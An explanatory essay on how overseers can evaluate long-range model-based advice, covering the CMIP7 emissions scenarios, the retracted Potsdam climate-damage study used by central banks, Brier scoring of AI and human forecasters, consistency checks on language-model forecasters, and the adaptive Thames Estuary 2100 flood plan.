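The modellers have now largely accepted the critics' point about emissions. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) presents the scenarios that climate models will run for the next IPCC reports. It says the highest emissions in earlier scenarios "have become implausible", citing cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emissions. The new High scenario reaches 3.3°C of warming in 2100 (Hausfather, 2026, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*). The highest scenarios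 in the three previous generations reached 4.6°C to 4.9°C.

President Trump falsely announced in May 2026 that the UN's climate committee, the IPCC, had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC doesn't produce the scenarios. Current policies lead to about 1.7°C less warming than RCP8.5, but it would also be misleading to credit climate policy with the whole difference. Hausfather and colleagues think progress on policy and technology accounts for about 0.7°C, because the average no-policy scenario reached only about 3.5°C. Even the 0.7°C is uncertain, since nobody can observe the world without climate policy and the estimate comes from the same family of models.

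In *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* (2026), Roger Pielke Jr., a longstanding critic of RCP8.5, now asks whether the top scenario that replaced it is realistic. In *Fool Us Once* (2026), he objects to a newspaper article, which Hausfather co-wrote, for calling the new scenarios "forecasts". His objection to the word is reasonable. If a specialist in these scenarios can use it in a newspaper, a minister's staff are likely to use it too.

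### Why nobody can simply mark a scenario right or wrong

A scenario is hard to judge once its assumptions have failed. RCP8.5 left out climate policy, but many governments then adopted some. Emissions were lower than the scenario projected, which might mean that the model was wrong about coal, that the policies worked, or both.

Scenarios also come without probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility "a subjective judgment" and decline to say how likely any of their seven scenarios is. This is reasonable, because researchers don't agree on how to calculate such probabilities. But without them, nobody can score the modellers as wrong if emissions in 2050 end up near the top or bottom of the range. The modellers even allow that the future may fall outside the range.

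A reader could easily miss that the scenarios also assume climate change does no damage to the economy or to people. Other researchers use the scenarios to estimate that damage, so leaving it out avoids counting it twice. But leaving it out also removes the feedback from warming to economic output that DICE includes, which matters most in the High scenario, where the damage would be greatest.

Advice can also change the outcome it describes. Wilson and colleagues note that many people credit *The Limits to Growth* with influencing how governments manage resources. If a warning leads people to avoid a shortage, the warning looks like a false alarm in the data.

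Physical climate models face some of the same problems, since they too depend on assumptions about future emissions. But researchers found a way to separate the two kinds of error. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, examined 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Over a few decades, warming is roughly proportional to the change in the energy that the atmosphere traps:

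$$\Delta T \approx k\,\Delta F$$

$\Delta T$ is the warming, $\Delta F$ is the change in trapped energy, and $k$ is the warming per unit of $\Delta F$, which the climate model is supposed to get right. Suppose a model projected 1°C of warming from an expected $\Delta F$ of 2 watts per square metre. If $\Delta F$ was really 1.4 and the planet warmed by 0.7°C, the projection was 0.3°C too high. But $k$ was 0.5 in both cases, so the error came from the emissions forecast, not the model's physics.

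Ten of the 17 projections matched observed warming as published. After the researchers corrected for the actual change in trapped energy, 14 did. This is strong evidence for the climate models, and an overseer can follow the method without being able to run them.

The same correction is much harder for a model of the economy. A researcher could put in the actual population and economic growth, but no single number represents climate policy, which ranges from Chinese factory subsidies to German electricity prices. And while $k$ stays much the same whatever people do, because it comes from physics, the response of coal use to a carbon price can change when a new technology arrives or a government falls.

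### The tests that modellers use

Wilson and colleagues reviewed six ways of testing the detailed models.

| Method | What modellers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | Start the model in the past and compare its results with the records | The future may not work like the past |
| Near-term observation | Compare old projections with later events | The models aren't built to capture short-term swings |
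| Stylised facts | Check for broad patterns, such as energy use rising with economic growth | It is hard to tell why a model misses |
| Model hierarchy | Test a much simpler model of the same system | The simple model may not cover the policy in question |
| Model comparison | Give several models the same assumptions | The models can share a mistake, and teams may drop outliers |
| Sensitivity analysis | Change the inputs and see how the results move | It doesn't test whether the model has the right structure |

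A deliberately simple model of world farming reproduced the main trends in cropland, production, yields and prices from 1961 to 2006. This gave some support to the larger models that share its basic ideas.

Historical simulations are rare and have the same weakness as the recalibration of World3, even though they seem like the most convincing test. In one, several combinations of settings reproduced past demand for transport energy about equally well. In others, the modellers changed their assumptions after seeing where the model went wrong. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but the same data can't then serve as an independent test of it. Wilson and colleagues say that evaluation doesn't make these models more reliable at predicting the future, which they don't see as the models' purpose.

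The people who test the models often helped build them. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the design of the new scenarios, also co-wrote the studies by Pedersen and colleagues and by Wilson and colleagues. Both studies report unflattering results, so there is no sign of a cover-up, and outsiders may lack the skills to run such complicated models. Still, a government that relies on the models should pay somebody independent to repeat the tests.

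### Filtering out scenarios that contradict recent history

The modellers' association, the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium, now publishes automatic checks, which Verpoort, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scenario Evaluation Criteria*. A scenario fails if its figures for past years differ too much from the records. According to the consortium's *Summary*, the limit is 20% above or below the recorded figure for carbon dioxide from energy and industry, for total energy use, and for coal, gas, oil and nuclear power. The checks cover 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2025, with extra leeway for the pandemic.

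Separate flags mark scenarios whose near-term projections look doubtful. For example, a medium-sized hydropower plant takes four to seven years to build, so a scenario is flagged if its hydropower capacity in 2030 is far above what the plants already announced would allow. Solar farms are much quicker to build, so the limits for solar are wider and come from market forecasts.

*Mitigation benchmarks from the 2025 community update of global emissions pathways*, by Riahi, Clarke and colleagues, applied an earlier version of the checks, mostly with a 25% limit, to nearly 1,600 scenarios. The table gives the results for 2025 and leaves out scenarios that didn't report the figure.

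| Figure for 2025 | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from energy and industry | 1,406 | 140 |
| Total energy use | 1,511 | 20 |
| Oil | 1,462 | 76 |
| Gas | 1,387 | 151 |
| Nuclear power | 840 | 698 |
| Coal | 572 | 966 |

Only 9% of the scenarios failed on total emissions, but 63% failed on coal. Errors that cancel out could explain part of this difference, but it could also arise without them, because coal causes only roughly two-fifths of these emissions. A scenario that was 30% wrong about coal and right about everything else would be only about 12% wrong about the total. Either way, a check on the total alone would have passed hundreds of scenarios with the wrong amount of coal.

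No scenario failed on total emissions in 2010 or 2015, and only one did in 2020, but many of the modellers already knew those figures when they ran their models. Failing in 2025 doesn't always mean that the model was bad. A scenario from 2019 might have shown what would happen if governments cut coal use sharply from 2020, a reasonable question even though they didn't. Such a scenario is now out of date, and a government shouldn't use it to plan for 2030.

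After further checks on feasibility and sustainability, Riahi and colleagues kept 162 scenarios as the basis for new benchmarks. The lowest peak warming they support is about 1.7°C. Without the filter, policymakers could still be choosing paths to 1.5°C that depended on emissions cuts the world never made.

The filter also catches reporting errors. In several older models, the reported solar capacity was far too low for the reported amount of solar electricity, and the IAM Consortium had to add an exception so that the check didn't penalise them too heavily. The check on solar capacity in 2025 compares models partly with another prediction rather than with history, because the IAM Consortium sets the limits using 2024 figures and a market forecast.

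A filter of this kind can't catch a mistake that hasn't yet affected the figures. RCP8.5 would probably have passed in 2012, and World3's scenarios for collapse and for milder decline could both have passed in 2020. The IAM Consortium's *Historical Vetting* lists 19 quantities, including solar and wind capacity, but no costs. A model that greatly overestimated the price of solar panels would fail only after the world had built many more of them than the model projected. Its modellers could then enter the correct capacity for 2025, and the model would pass without any change to the equations that made solar power too expensive.

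## The retracted estimate of climate damages that central banks used

Checking a model against history only works if the historical records are right. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published an estimate of climate damage in Nature that used badly wrong records for one country. They projected that climate change would leave world income 19% lower within 26 years than it would otherwise be. The cost would reach $38 trillion a year by 2049, according to Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers withdrawn research.

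The 19% loss is relative to a world without climate change. If income would otherwise grow by 2% a year, it would be 67% higher after 26 years, and a 19% reduction from that level would still leave it 36% higher than today.

### From local weather to world income

DICE's damage function is a curve that its modellers chose and then fitted to other people's estimates. The Potsdam researchers worked from records of weather and economic output. As PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains, they used data for regions within countries, because a national average hides local weather. They included daily variability and extremes as well as average conditions, and estimated how long the effects on growth last. In simplified form, their method fits an equation like this to the records:

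$$g_{r,t} = a_r + b_t + \sum_{k=0}^{K} \beta_k\,\Delta T_{r,t-k} + \dots$$

$g_{r,t}$ is economic growth in region $r$ in year $t$. $a_r$ is the region's usual growth, and $b_t$ is the effect of anything that affected every region that year, such as a global recession. $\Delta T_{r,t-k}$ is the change in temperature $k$ years earlier, and $\beta_k$ is its effect on growth in year $t$. The dots stand for similar terms for rainfall and other weather. The researchers used a computer to find the effects that best fit the records, then applied them to each region's projected climate and combined the results into a world total.

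The number of years, $K$, greatly affects the estimated loss. Suppose 1°C of warming cuts growth by half a percentage point in the year it happens. If the effect stops there, output ends up 0.5% lower. If the effect halves each year, the eventual loss is about 1%. If it stays at half a point for ten years, the loss is about 5%. The study found substantial effects up to eight to ten years later, according to *New NGFS scenarios*, an analysis by economists at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO.

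### Into the central banks' scenarios

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors, publishes scenarios that its members and commercial banks can use to test how climate change might affect them. In November 2024, less than seven months after the study came out, the network released the fifth version, Phase V, which used a damage function taken from the study. The NGFS (2024) reported that projected losses in 2050 had risen from 2% of world output to 7% in its most ambitious scenario, and from 5% to 15% under current policies. Most of the increase came from the lasting effects of climate shocks.

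The network warned users that the estimates were very uncertain and left out tipping points and long-term adaptation. It also removed a safety margin. Earlier versions had paired pessimistic assumptions with a damage function that probably underestimated losses. Phase V replaced those assumptions with middle-of-the-range ones.

Some readers thought the new losses were still too small. *NGFS scenarios and the damage done*, by the campaign group Carbon Tracker, put the new losses at 30% of world output by 2100 with 3°C of warming, and objected that the scenarios still assumed strong economic growth. The loss in DICE-2023 is 3.1% at the same temperature. The tenfold gap doesn't show which estimate is wrong, but it would have been a good reason to look closely at both.

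Wenz had also co-written the damage function that the new one replaced, so the network was relying on some of the same expertise as before. Using the people who know the subject best is not improper, but it meant the network had more need for somebody else to check the work.

Outside central banking, the US Congressional Budget Office mentioned the study in a December 2024 report and the OECD cited it, according to Legal Insurrection (2025), a conservative American blog. It is less clear how many decisions the study changed. *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*, by the accounting and consulting firm Forvis Mazars, lists stress tests by six central banks and supervisors, including the Bank of England and the Bank of Japan. All six used earlier versions of the scenarios, so they didn't depend on this estimate.

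### Removing one country at a time

Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang published the first of two critiques in Nature in August 2025. They noted that the study projected a 62% loss for 2100 under high emissions, about three times as large as similar earlier estimates.

A surprising result can still be correct. Nearly 3,000 projections of solar costs were too pessimistic, and anyone who had forecast the actual fall in costs would have looked like an outlier. So the critics needed to find out what was producing the 62% figure.

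They used a *leave-one-out test*, which repeats a calculation with one piece of the data missing each time. If $\hat\theta$ is the estimate from all the countries and $\hat\theta_{(-i)}$ is the estimate without country $i$, then that country's influence is

$$\hat\theta - \hat\theta_{(-i)}$$

Suppose six countries each have a year that is 1°C hotter than usual, and their growth falls by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 10.5 percentage points. The average fall is 2 points. Leaving out any one of the first five countries gives an average between 2.3 and 2.4. Leaving out the sixth gives 0.3, so most of the average comes from that one country.

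In the Potsdam data, that country was Uzbekistan. According to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*, removing any other country barely changed the projections, but removing Uzbekistan cut the projected loss in 2100 from 62% to 23%, close to earlier estimates. The projected loss in 2050 fell from 19% to 6%.

The critics then found that the Uzbek figures showed the economy shrinking by almost 90% in 2000 and some regions growing by more than 90% in 2010. World Bank figures show nothing like this. A standard regression squares its errors, so missing a 90-point swing counts 900 times as much as missing a 3-point one. The regression therefore gives heavy weight to explaining the false collapse, and with ten years of earlier weather to choose from, there are many chances for something to seem to fit.

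PIK traced the false collapse to a currency conversion. The figures for 1995 to 1999 came from a different source than the later figures, and somebody had converted them at market exchange rates instead of rates adjusted for local prices. This explains the jump between 1999 and 2000, but PIK's answers don't explain the jump in 2010.

Anyone who sorted the growth figures from lowest to highest would probably have noticed a problem, even without knowing any climate science. Hsiang admitted that it isn't intuitive for such a small country to matter so much in a large dataset, which may be why nobody had looked.

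Before publication, one of Nature's reviewers found the paper well explained but wrote, "I have a hard time in believing the results, which seem unintuitively large". The reviewer approved the paper after some discussion with the researchers. In the department store experiments, people's intuitions led them to reject correct answers, so the reviewer had some reason to distrust this intuition. But a leave-one-out test would have provided a way to check it by computer.

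### Regions that share an economy

Christof Schötz, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich and PIK, published the second critique a week later. It concerned the study's uncertainty range, which the researchers had calculated as if regions were more independent than they were. If Germany goes into recession, for example, output falls in Bavaria and Saxony together, so they aren't two separate pieces of evidence of how weather affects output.

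A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If $n$ regions all have the same correlation $\rho$ with one another, they provide as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent regions. Twenty regions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two, and the true margin of error is more than three times as wide as it would be for 20 independent regions. Schötz argued that the study's results were no longer statistically significant after a proper correction.

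A leave-one-out test would not have found this problem, because no single country causes it. The test can also miss a data error that affects two countries. If two of the six countries in the example had a false fall of 10.5 points, leaving out either one would still give an average fall of 2.3 points, although the other four countries average only 0.25.

The third objection came from Gregory Hopper of the Bank Policy Institute, an American banking lobby group. He argued that the study probably exaggerated damage by adding up delayed effects without letting them fade, according to *Climate economics isn't broken*, published by the EDHEC Climate Institute at a French business school. That is the difference between 5% and 1% in the earlier example, and it concerns the same lasting effects that caused most of the increase in the NGFS's losses. Banks may well prefer smaller estimates of climate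 risk, but an overseer can test Hopper's argument without trusting his motives.

### 17% or 6%

Kotz, Levermann and Wenz posted a revised analysis on the day the first critique appeared. They corrected the Uzbek data for 1995 to 1999 and dropped growth figures calculated by comparing two different sources. They also added a curved trend so that gradual economic changes would not be counted as effects of the weather. Their uncertainty estimates allowed for correlations between regions up to 500 kilometres apart.

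| Version | Loss by mid-century | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 19% | 11% to 29% |
| Original method without Uzbekistan | 6% | not given |
| Researchers' revision | 17% | 6% to 31% |

PIK said the revision had not significantly changed the central estimate. Hsiang objected to the new trend, saying that scientists shouldn't change the setup of an experiment to get the answer they want. PIK replied that every change responded to a point in the critiques, and that the estimate now stayed within the main uncertainty range when Uzbekistan was left out.

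That last test is not very demanding, because the range is so wide that even the critics' 6% falls at its edge. PIK's answers also give a single new estimate for the corrected data and the added controls together, so they don't show how much of the 17% depends on the trend. But the researchers released the updated data and code, so others can work this out.

Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision had not resolved the uncertainty problem, because distant regions can still belong to the same economic zone. The researchers replied that correlations weakened with distance. In a statement from PIK (2025), they added that they had also shown the uncertainty ranges with a 1,000-kilometre limit, and with regions grouped by country as Schötz had suggested. Schötz's point seems right for large countries such as Russia, where Moscow and Vladivostok are more than 6,000 kilometres apart but share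 a currency, a government and a central bank.

Other studies don't settle which figure is right either. EDHEC's researchers used different data and found losses of the same order of magnitude as the Potsdam study did, which they take as support for it. But 6% and 17% are roughly the same order of magnitude too, so the EDHEC result gives a bank little help in choosing between them. It is evidence that climate change does serious economic damage, which Hsiang doesn't dispute.

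### The retraction

The researchers retracted the study on 3 December 2025 because the changes were too large for a correction. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) took full responsibility for the original mistake, thanked all four critics by name and said the researchers would submit a new version for peer review, but gave no date.

The NGFS had responded to the August critiques by telling users on its website that the revision had "limited impacts on results". This was the researchers' own view of work that no reviewer had yet checked. After the retraction, the NGFS (2025) told users to bear it in mind when interpreting Phase V. It promised a new method by the end of 2026 and said a new independent scientific committee would advise on future scenarios. The reports it published between April and late October 2026 did not include replacement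 long-term scenarios.

Many of Phase V's results, such as those on the cost of moving to clean energy, don't use the damage estimate, so Pielke went too far when he argued in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism* that the only proper response was to ignore Phase V altogether. But the network gave users no replacement for the estimate. If the 15% loss under current policies shrank in the same proportion as the study's 19% did without Uzbekistan, it would be about 5%, the same as in Phase IV. This is a rough calculation, but a bank that had planned for 15% would want to know about it.

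Pielke considers the case a failure because a flawed paper passed peer review and gained great influence over financial regulation. EDHEC's researchers consider it a success because outsiders found the errors, the researchers who wrote it responded, and Nature demanded a new review. They also point out that much climate finance research is proprietary. The critics could remove Uzbekistan from the analysis only because they had the data, and nobody outside a private consultancy could run a similar check on its model.

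Both accounts are accurate. Scientists corrected the paper in under 20 months, which is reasonably quick, but this was too late to be useful to the central banks, which had adopted the estimate nine months before the first critique appeared. The fourth version of *Data and code for "The economic commitment of climate change"* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024) went online about two weeks before Phase V came out, so the network could have paid somebody to run a leave-one-out test before asking its members to rely on the result.

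The test didn't require anyone to simulate the world economy. An overseer could also run it on an AI adviser's analysis if the adviser hands over the data and code. It would be much harder to use on advice that comes directly from a language model, because removing one source would require retraining the model. Restricting the adviser to approved sources, as the Emirati Cabinet does, would probably not have helped, because in early 2025 a Nature paper that central banks had adopted would have been an obvious source to approve.

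## Judging long-range advice by its short-range predictions

The critics of the Potsdam study could test it because they had its data and code. An overseer may get nothing from an AI adviser except its answers, and must then judge it by how good its earlier answers were. People already judge weather forecasters this way, because they can see whether it rained even if they can't check the forecaster's reasoning. Advice about a hospital or a flood barrier is rare, and it takes years to learn whether it was good, so the overseer has to assume that an adviser who does well on short-range questions will also do well on long-range ones.

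### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters usually answer in probabilities, so counting right and wrong answers doesn't work well. A common measure is the *Brier score*:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - Y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $Y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the clinic's adviser answered four questions last year.

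| Question | Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will referrals exceed 1,400 this quarter? | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Will a consultant resign by June? | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Will snow close the clinic for a day? | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Will the nearest hospital shorten its waits? | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |

The average is 0.225. Somebody who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25, so this adviser has barely beaten a person who knows nothing.

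The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If an event has a probability of $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when $p = q$. For an event with a 70% chance, the expected score is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for hedging at 50%, and 0.30 for exaggerating to 100%. An overseer who only counted how often the adviser was on the right side of 50% would reward the exaggerated forecast as much as the honest one.

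A useful record also requires many questions. Suppose one adviser correctly gives each of a series of events a 70% chance, and another always answers 50%. Their expected scores differ by 0.04, but because luck also affects the scores, it takes about 84 unrelated questions for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. A clinic could collect 84 weekly predictions in under two years, whereas carrying out 84 two-year plans one after another would take 168 years.

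### AI against skilled human forecasters

ForecastBench is a continuing test that compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. In July 2026 the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from theirs, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. AI had already matched the superforecasters in May on questions drawn from data series such as share prices. Other questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and often concern one-off events. A system from the company Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on these questions.

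Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has since extended the comparison statistically. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats.

Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy market prices. ForecastBench gave some systems the current market price, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 527 forecasters, found that none of them, including the superforecasters' median, clearly beat the price they were given. Copying a good market is a sensible way to forecast, but no market exists for how many patients family doctors will send to one clinic. An overseer who wants an adviser for questions like that should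 find out how well it forecasts without a price to copy.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for six seasons. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did.

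| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. In the spring, according to Metaculus, the bot team did better than the professionals on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. But there were only 21 numerical and nine multiple-choice questions.

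An overseer in late 2026 can reasonably treat the best AI forecasters as roughly equal to very good human ones on questions like these. But the horizons are short, since the spring contest opened in January and all its questions resolved by the end of May. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March.

If researchers test an AI in 2026 by asking it to predict the past decade as if it were still 2016, the model has probably read about what happened. Even when they choose events from after a model's training, its web searches can turn up later articles. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that Metaculus distrusts claims of AI superiority based on past questions for this reason. So a long-range record for an AI adviser mostly has to build up in real time, and developers will probably have replaced the model long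 before the results come in.

### How accuracy falls with distance

Epidemics show how quickly a good short-range record can lose its value. In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a university laboratory set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths in 55 places over 79 weeks. The most consistently accurate forecast combined all the eligible models.

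*Spatiotemporal prediction of COVID-19 cases using inter- and intra-county proxies* reports that all 23 models in a Hub analysis became less accurate as the forecast horizon lengthened from one week to four. Cramer and colleagues found that errors at 20 weeks were three to five times as large as at one week. Twenty weeks is less than half the time the clinic's new staff spend in training.

Amplifying feedback loops are one reason for this. Suppose an infection is spreading by 12% a week and a model estimates 10%. Actual new cases will exceed its forecast by 2% after one week, 7% after four and 43% after 20. Somebody who scored only the one-week forecasts would think the model was excellent. People also change their behaviour when an epidemic gets worse, sometimes because they have seen a forecast.

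A separate project, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths up to a year ahead. Its teams made projections under four sets of assumptions, for example with high or low vaccination and a more or less infectious variant. As with the emissions scenarios, a poor match with reality could mean that the assumptions were wrong, that the models were wrong, or both.

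Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, tried to separate the two. They excluded the weeks after an unexpected variant had taken over, then kept only the scenarios whose assumptions had come closest to the facts, which left 31% of the original projections. Within this subset, the combined projections were more reliable than any single model. Their 95% ranges contained the true number about 79% of the time, compared with about 41% for a typical single model. An overseer who took the combined ranges literally would still have found the true number outside them about four times as often as expected.

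Variants invalidated the assumptions in seven of the 14 published rounds, after 22 weeks on average. The Hub also took an average of five weeks to publish projections once the assumptions were agreed, and Omicron made one round outdated before the Hub could release it. Nobody could have known in advance which 31% of the projections would be worth scoring.

Evidence spanning decades is much rarer. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analysed forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy fell faster on the topics where specialists had no advantage at short range. This gives some support for judging advisers by their short-range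 records, at least within one topic. But the researchers deliberately chose things that rarely change, which are easier to forecast than, say, a pandemic.

Advisers who disagree about the long run can also have similar short-range records. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters and subject experts estimated risks to humanity over the coming century. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored both groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate. Three years of results therefore gave a government little reason to prefer either estimate.

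### A forecast is not yet advice

A manager who asks whether to hire needs to know how long the waiting list would be with and without the new staff. An adviser can be very good at predicting what will happen and still get this comparison wrong.

Suppose 200 clinics are trying to meet a waiting-time target. Half have fast-growing lists, and most of those hire staff. The other half have steady lists, and most of those don't hire. The table shows the share of clinics in each group that miss the target.

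| | Clinics that hire | Clinics that don't hire |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing list | 70% of 80 clinics | 90% of 20 clinics |
| Steady list | 10% of 20 clinics | 30% of 80 clinics |
| All clinics | 58% | 42% |

Hiring cuts a clinic's chance of missing the target by 20 percentage points, whether the clinic starts out in more trouble or less. But clinics in more trouble are more likely to hire, so the clinics that hire miss the target more often. An adviser who knew only whether a clinic was hiring would give the hiring clinics a 58% chance of missing the target and the others 42%. Those forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and over hundreds of clinics they would get a better Brier score than giving every clinic 50%. A manager who read them as advice would wrongly conclude that hiring does harm.

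Forecasting tournaments rarely test advice. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks decision-makers struggle to use the probability of a single outcome without also knowing why it is likely and what would change it. De Neufville, a forecaster who has been working with an AI forecasting company, expects AI to help by answering many such questions cheaply. It probably will, but scoring the answers is still hard. A clinic deciding whether to hire, for example, will either hire or not, so forecasts about the option it rejects can't be checked. The Scenario Modeling Hub came closer to giving advice than the Forecast Hub did, but Howerton and colleagues could only score the scenarios that more or less came true.

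Experiments can fill part of the gap. If a health service chose at random which clinics got new staff first, it could compare them with the clinics still waiting and score the adviser's prediction of the difference. That would work for hiring at many clinics, but not for a decision a country makes once.

### Looking for contradictions

An overseer who can't wait for results can still check whether an adviser's answers are consistent with each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives a football example. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting past the group stage. If it answers 40%, the overseer knows before the tournament starts that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

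They tried this on GPT-4 with several kinds of question. A question and its opposite should have probabilities that add up to 100%, but GPT-4 missed by more than 20 percentage points on 11% of the pairs. Rewording a question changed the answer by that much 12.5% of the time. The model failed 59% of the tests of conditional probability, which check that

$$P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$$

That last figure sounds much worse than it is. Fluri and colleagues compared the square root of the difference with their threshold, so a mismatch of just over four percentage points counted as a failure.

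GPT-4 is an old model, and *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the newer models it tested did very well on two simple checks of the outcomes within an event. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found many contradictions in a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 when they asked it related questions separately.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used ten consistency checks to test whether more consistent AI forecasters are also more accurate. On one set of questions, scores on a check of conditional probability had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores, so the more consistent forecasters were usually more accurate. A simpler check, which compares the probabilities given to an event and its opposite, was much less dependable, with a correlation of 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36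 on another. Paleka and colleagues tested only a few forecasters, and noted that better models may simply be better at both consistency and accuracy.

Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted a forecasting model's answers to make them more consistent with each other. The adjusted answers passed more of the consistency checks they had been adjusted for, but they didn't reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate. Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of removing contradictions.

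| Method | Contradictions removed | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Move the answers to the nearest consistent set | All | 2.8% better |
| Ask a language model with no special training to reconcile them | All | 4.0% worse |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the forecaster's reasoning | 82% to 90% | 9.3% better |

The trained model improved accuracy the most, even though it left some contradictions in place. Without the forecaster's written reasoning, its gain shrank to 2.7%, so an overseer who ignores that reasoning may lose useful evidence.

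Forecasts can easily be consistent and wrong. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything would pass seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues used. More realistically, an adviser who doesn't know that a shorter waiting list attracts referrals might give the list a 90% chance of being below 600 after two years, a 95% chance of being below 700, and a 10% chance of being 600 or more. These answers are consistent because they all come from the same mistaken picture of the clinic, but the list ends up at 870.

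Failing a check is therefore much stronger evidence against an adviser than passing is in its favor. The checks take little time or effort, so an overseer should probably run them on any adviser, but mainly to reject bad ones.

### A flood plan built to be corrected

If nobody can tell in advance whether long-range advice is right, the adviser can at least make it easy to correct. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, did this in Thames Estuary 2100, its plan for the tidal Thames, published in 2012. About 1.4 million people there are at risk of flooding. The planners prepared mainly for water levels to rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100, but wanted to be able to cope with a rise of as much as 2.7 metres.

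The planners had no agreed probabilities for that range, which makes this a decision under deep uncertainty. Building for 2.7 metres straight away could waste billions of pounds, while building for 90 centimetres could leave London exposed. The plan instead sets out several routes through the century. All begin with maintaining and improving the present defences. They split later, when one option is to upgrade the Thames Barrier, whose movable gates protect central London, and another is to build a new barrier further downstream. This approach is called *adaptive planning*.

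To know when to switch routes, the agency tracks ten indicators. They include sea level, the height of storm surges, the condition of the defences, how often staff close the barrier, and how much people have built on the floodplain. Each major decision has to come early enough for engineers to finish the work before the old defences stop being adequate. If those defences can cope with a rise of $h_{\text{limit}}$, the sea is rising at a rate $r$ and the new works take $L$ years, then the latest safe moment to decide is when the rise reaches

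$$h_{\text{decide}} = h_{\text{limit}} - rL$$

Suppose the defences can cope with 50 centimetres, a new barrier takes 25 years and the sea has already risen by 30 centimetres. (These are invented figures.)

| Rate of rise | Rise at which to decide | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm a year | 37.5 cm | 15 years |
| 8 mm a year | 30 cm | None |
| 10 mm a year | 25 cm | 5 years too late |

The overseers need to know how high the sea is now, how fast it is rising and how long a barrier takes to build, but they don't need to settle how high the sea will be in 2100. People can measure the current height and the rate of rise, and they have at least some experience of how long barriers take to build.

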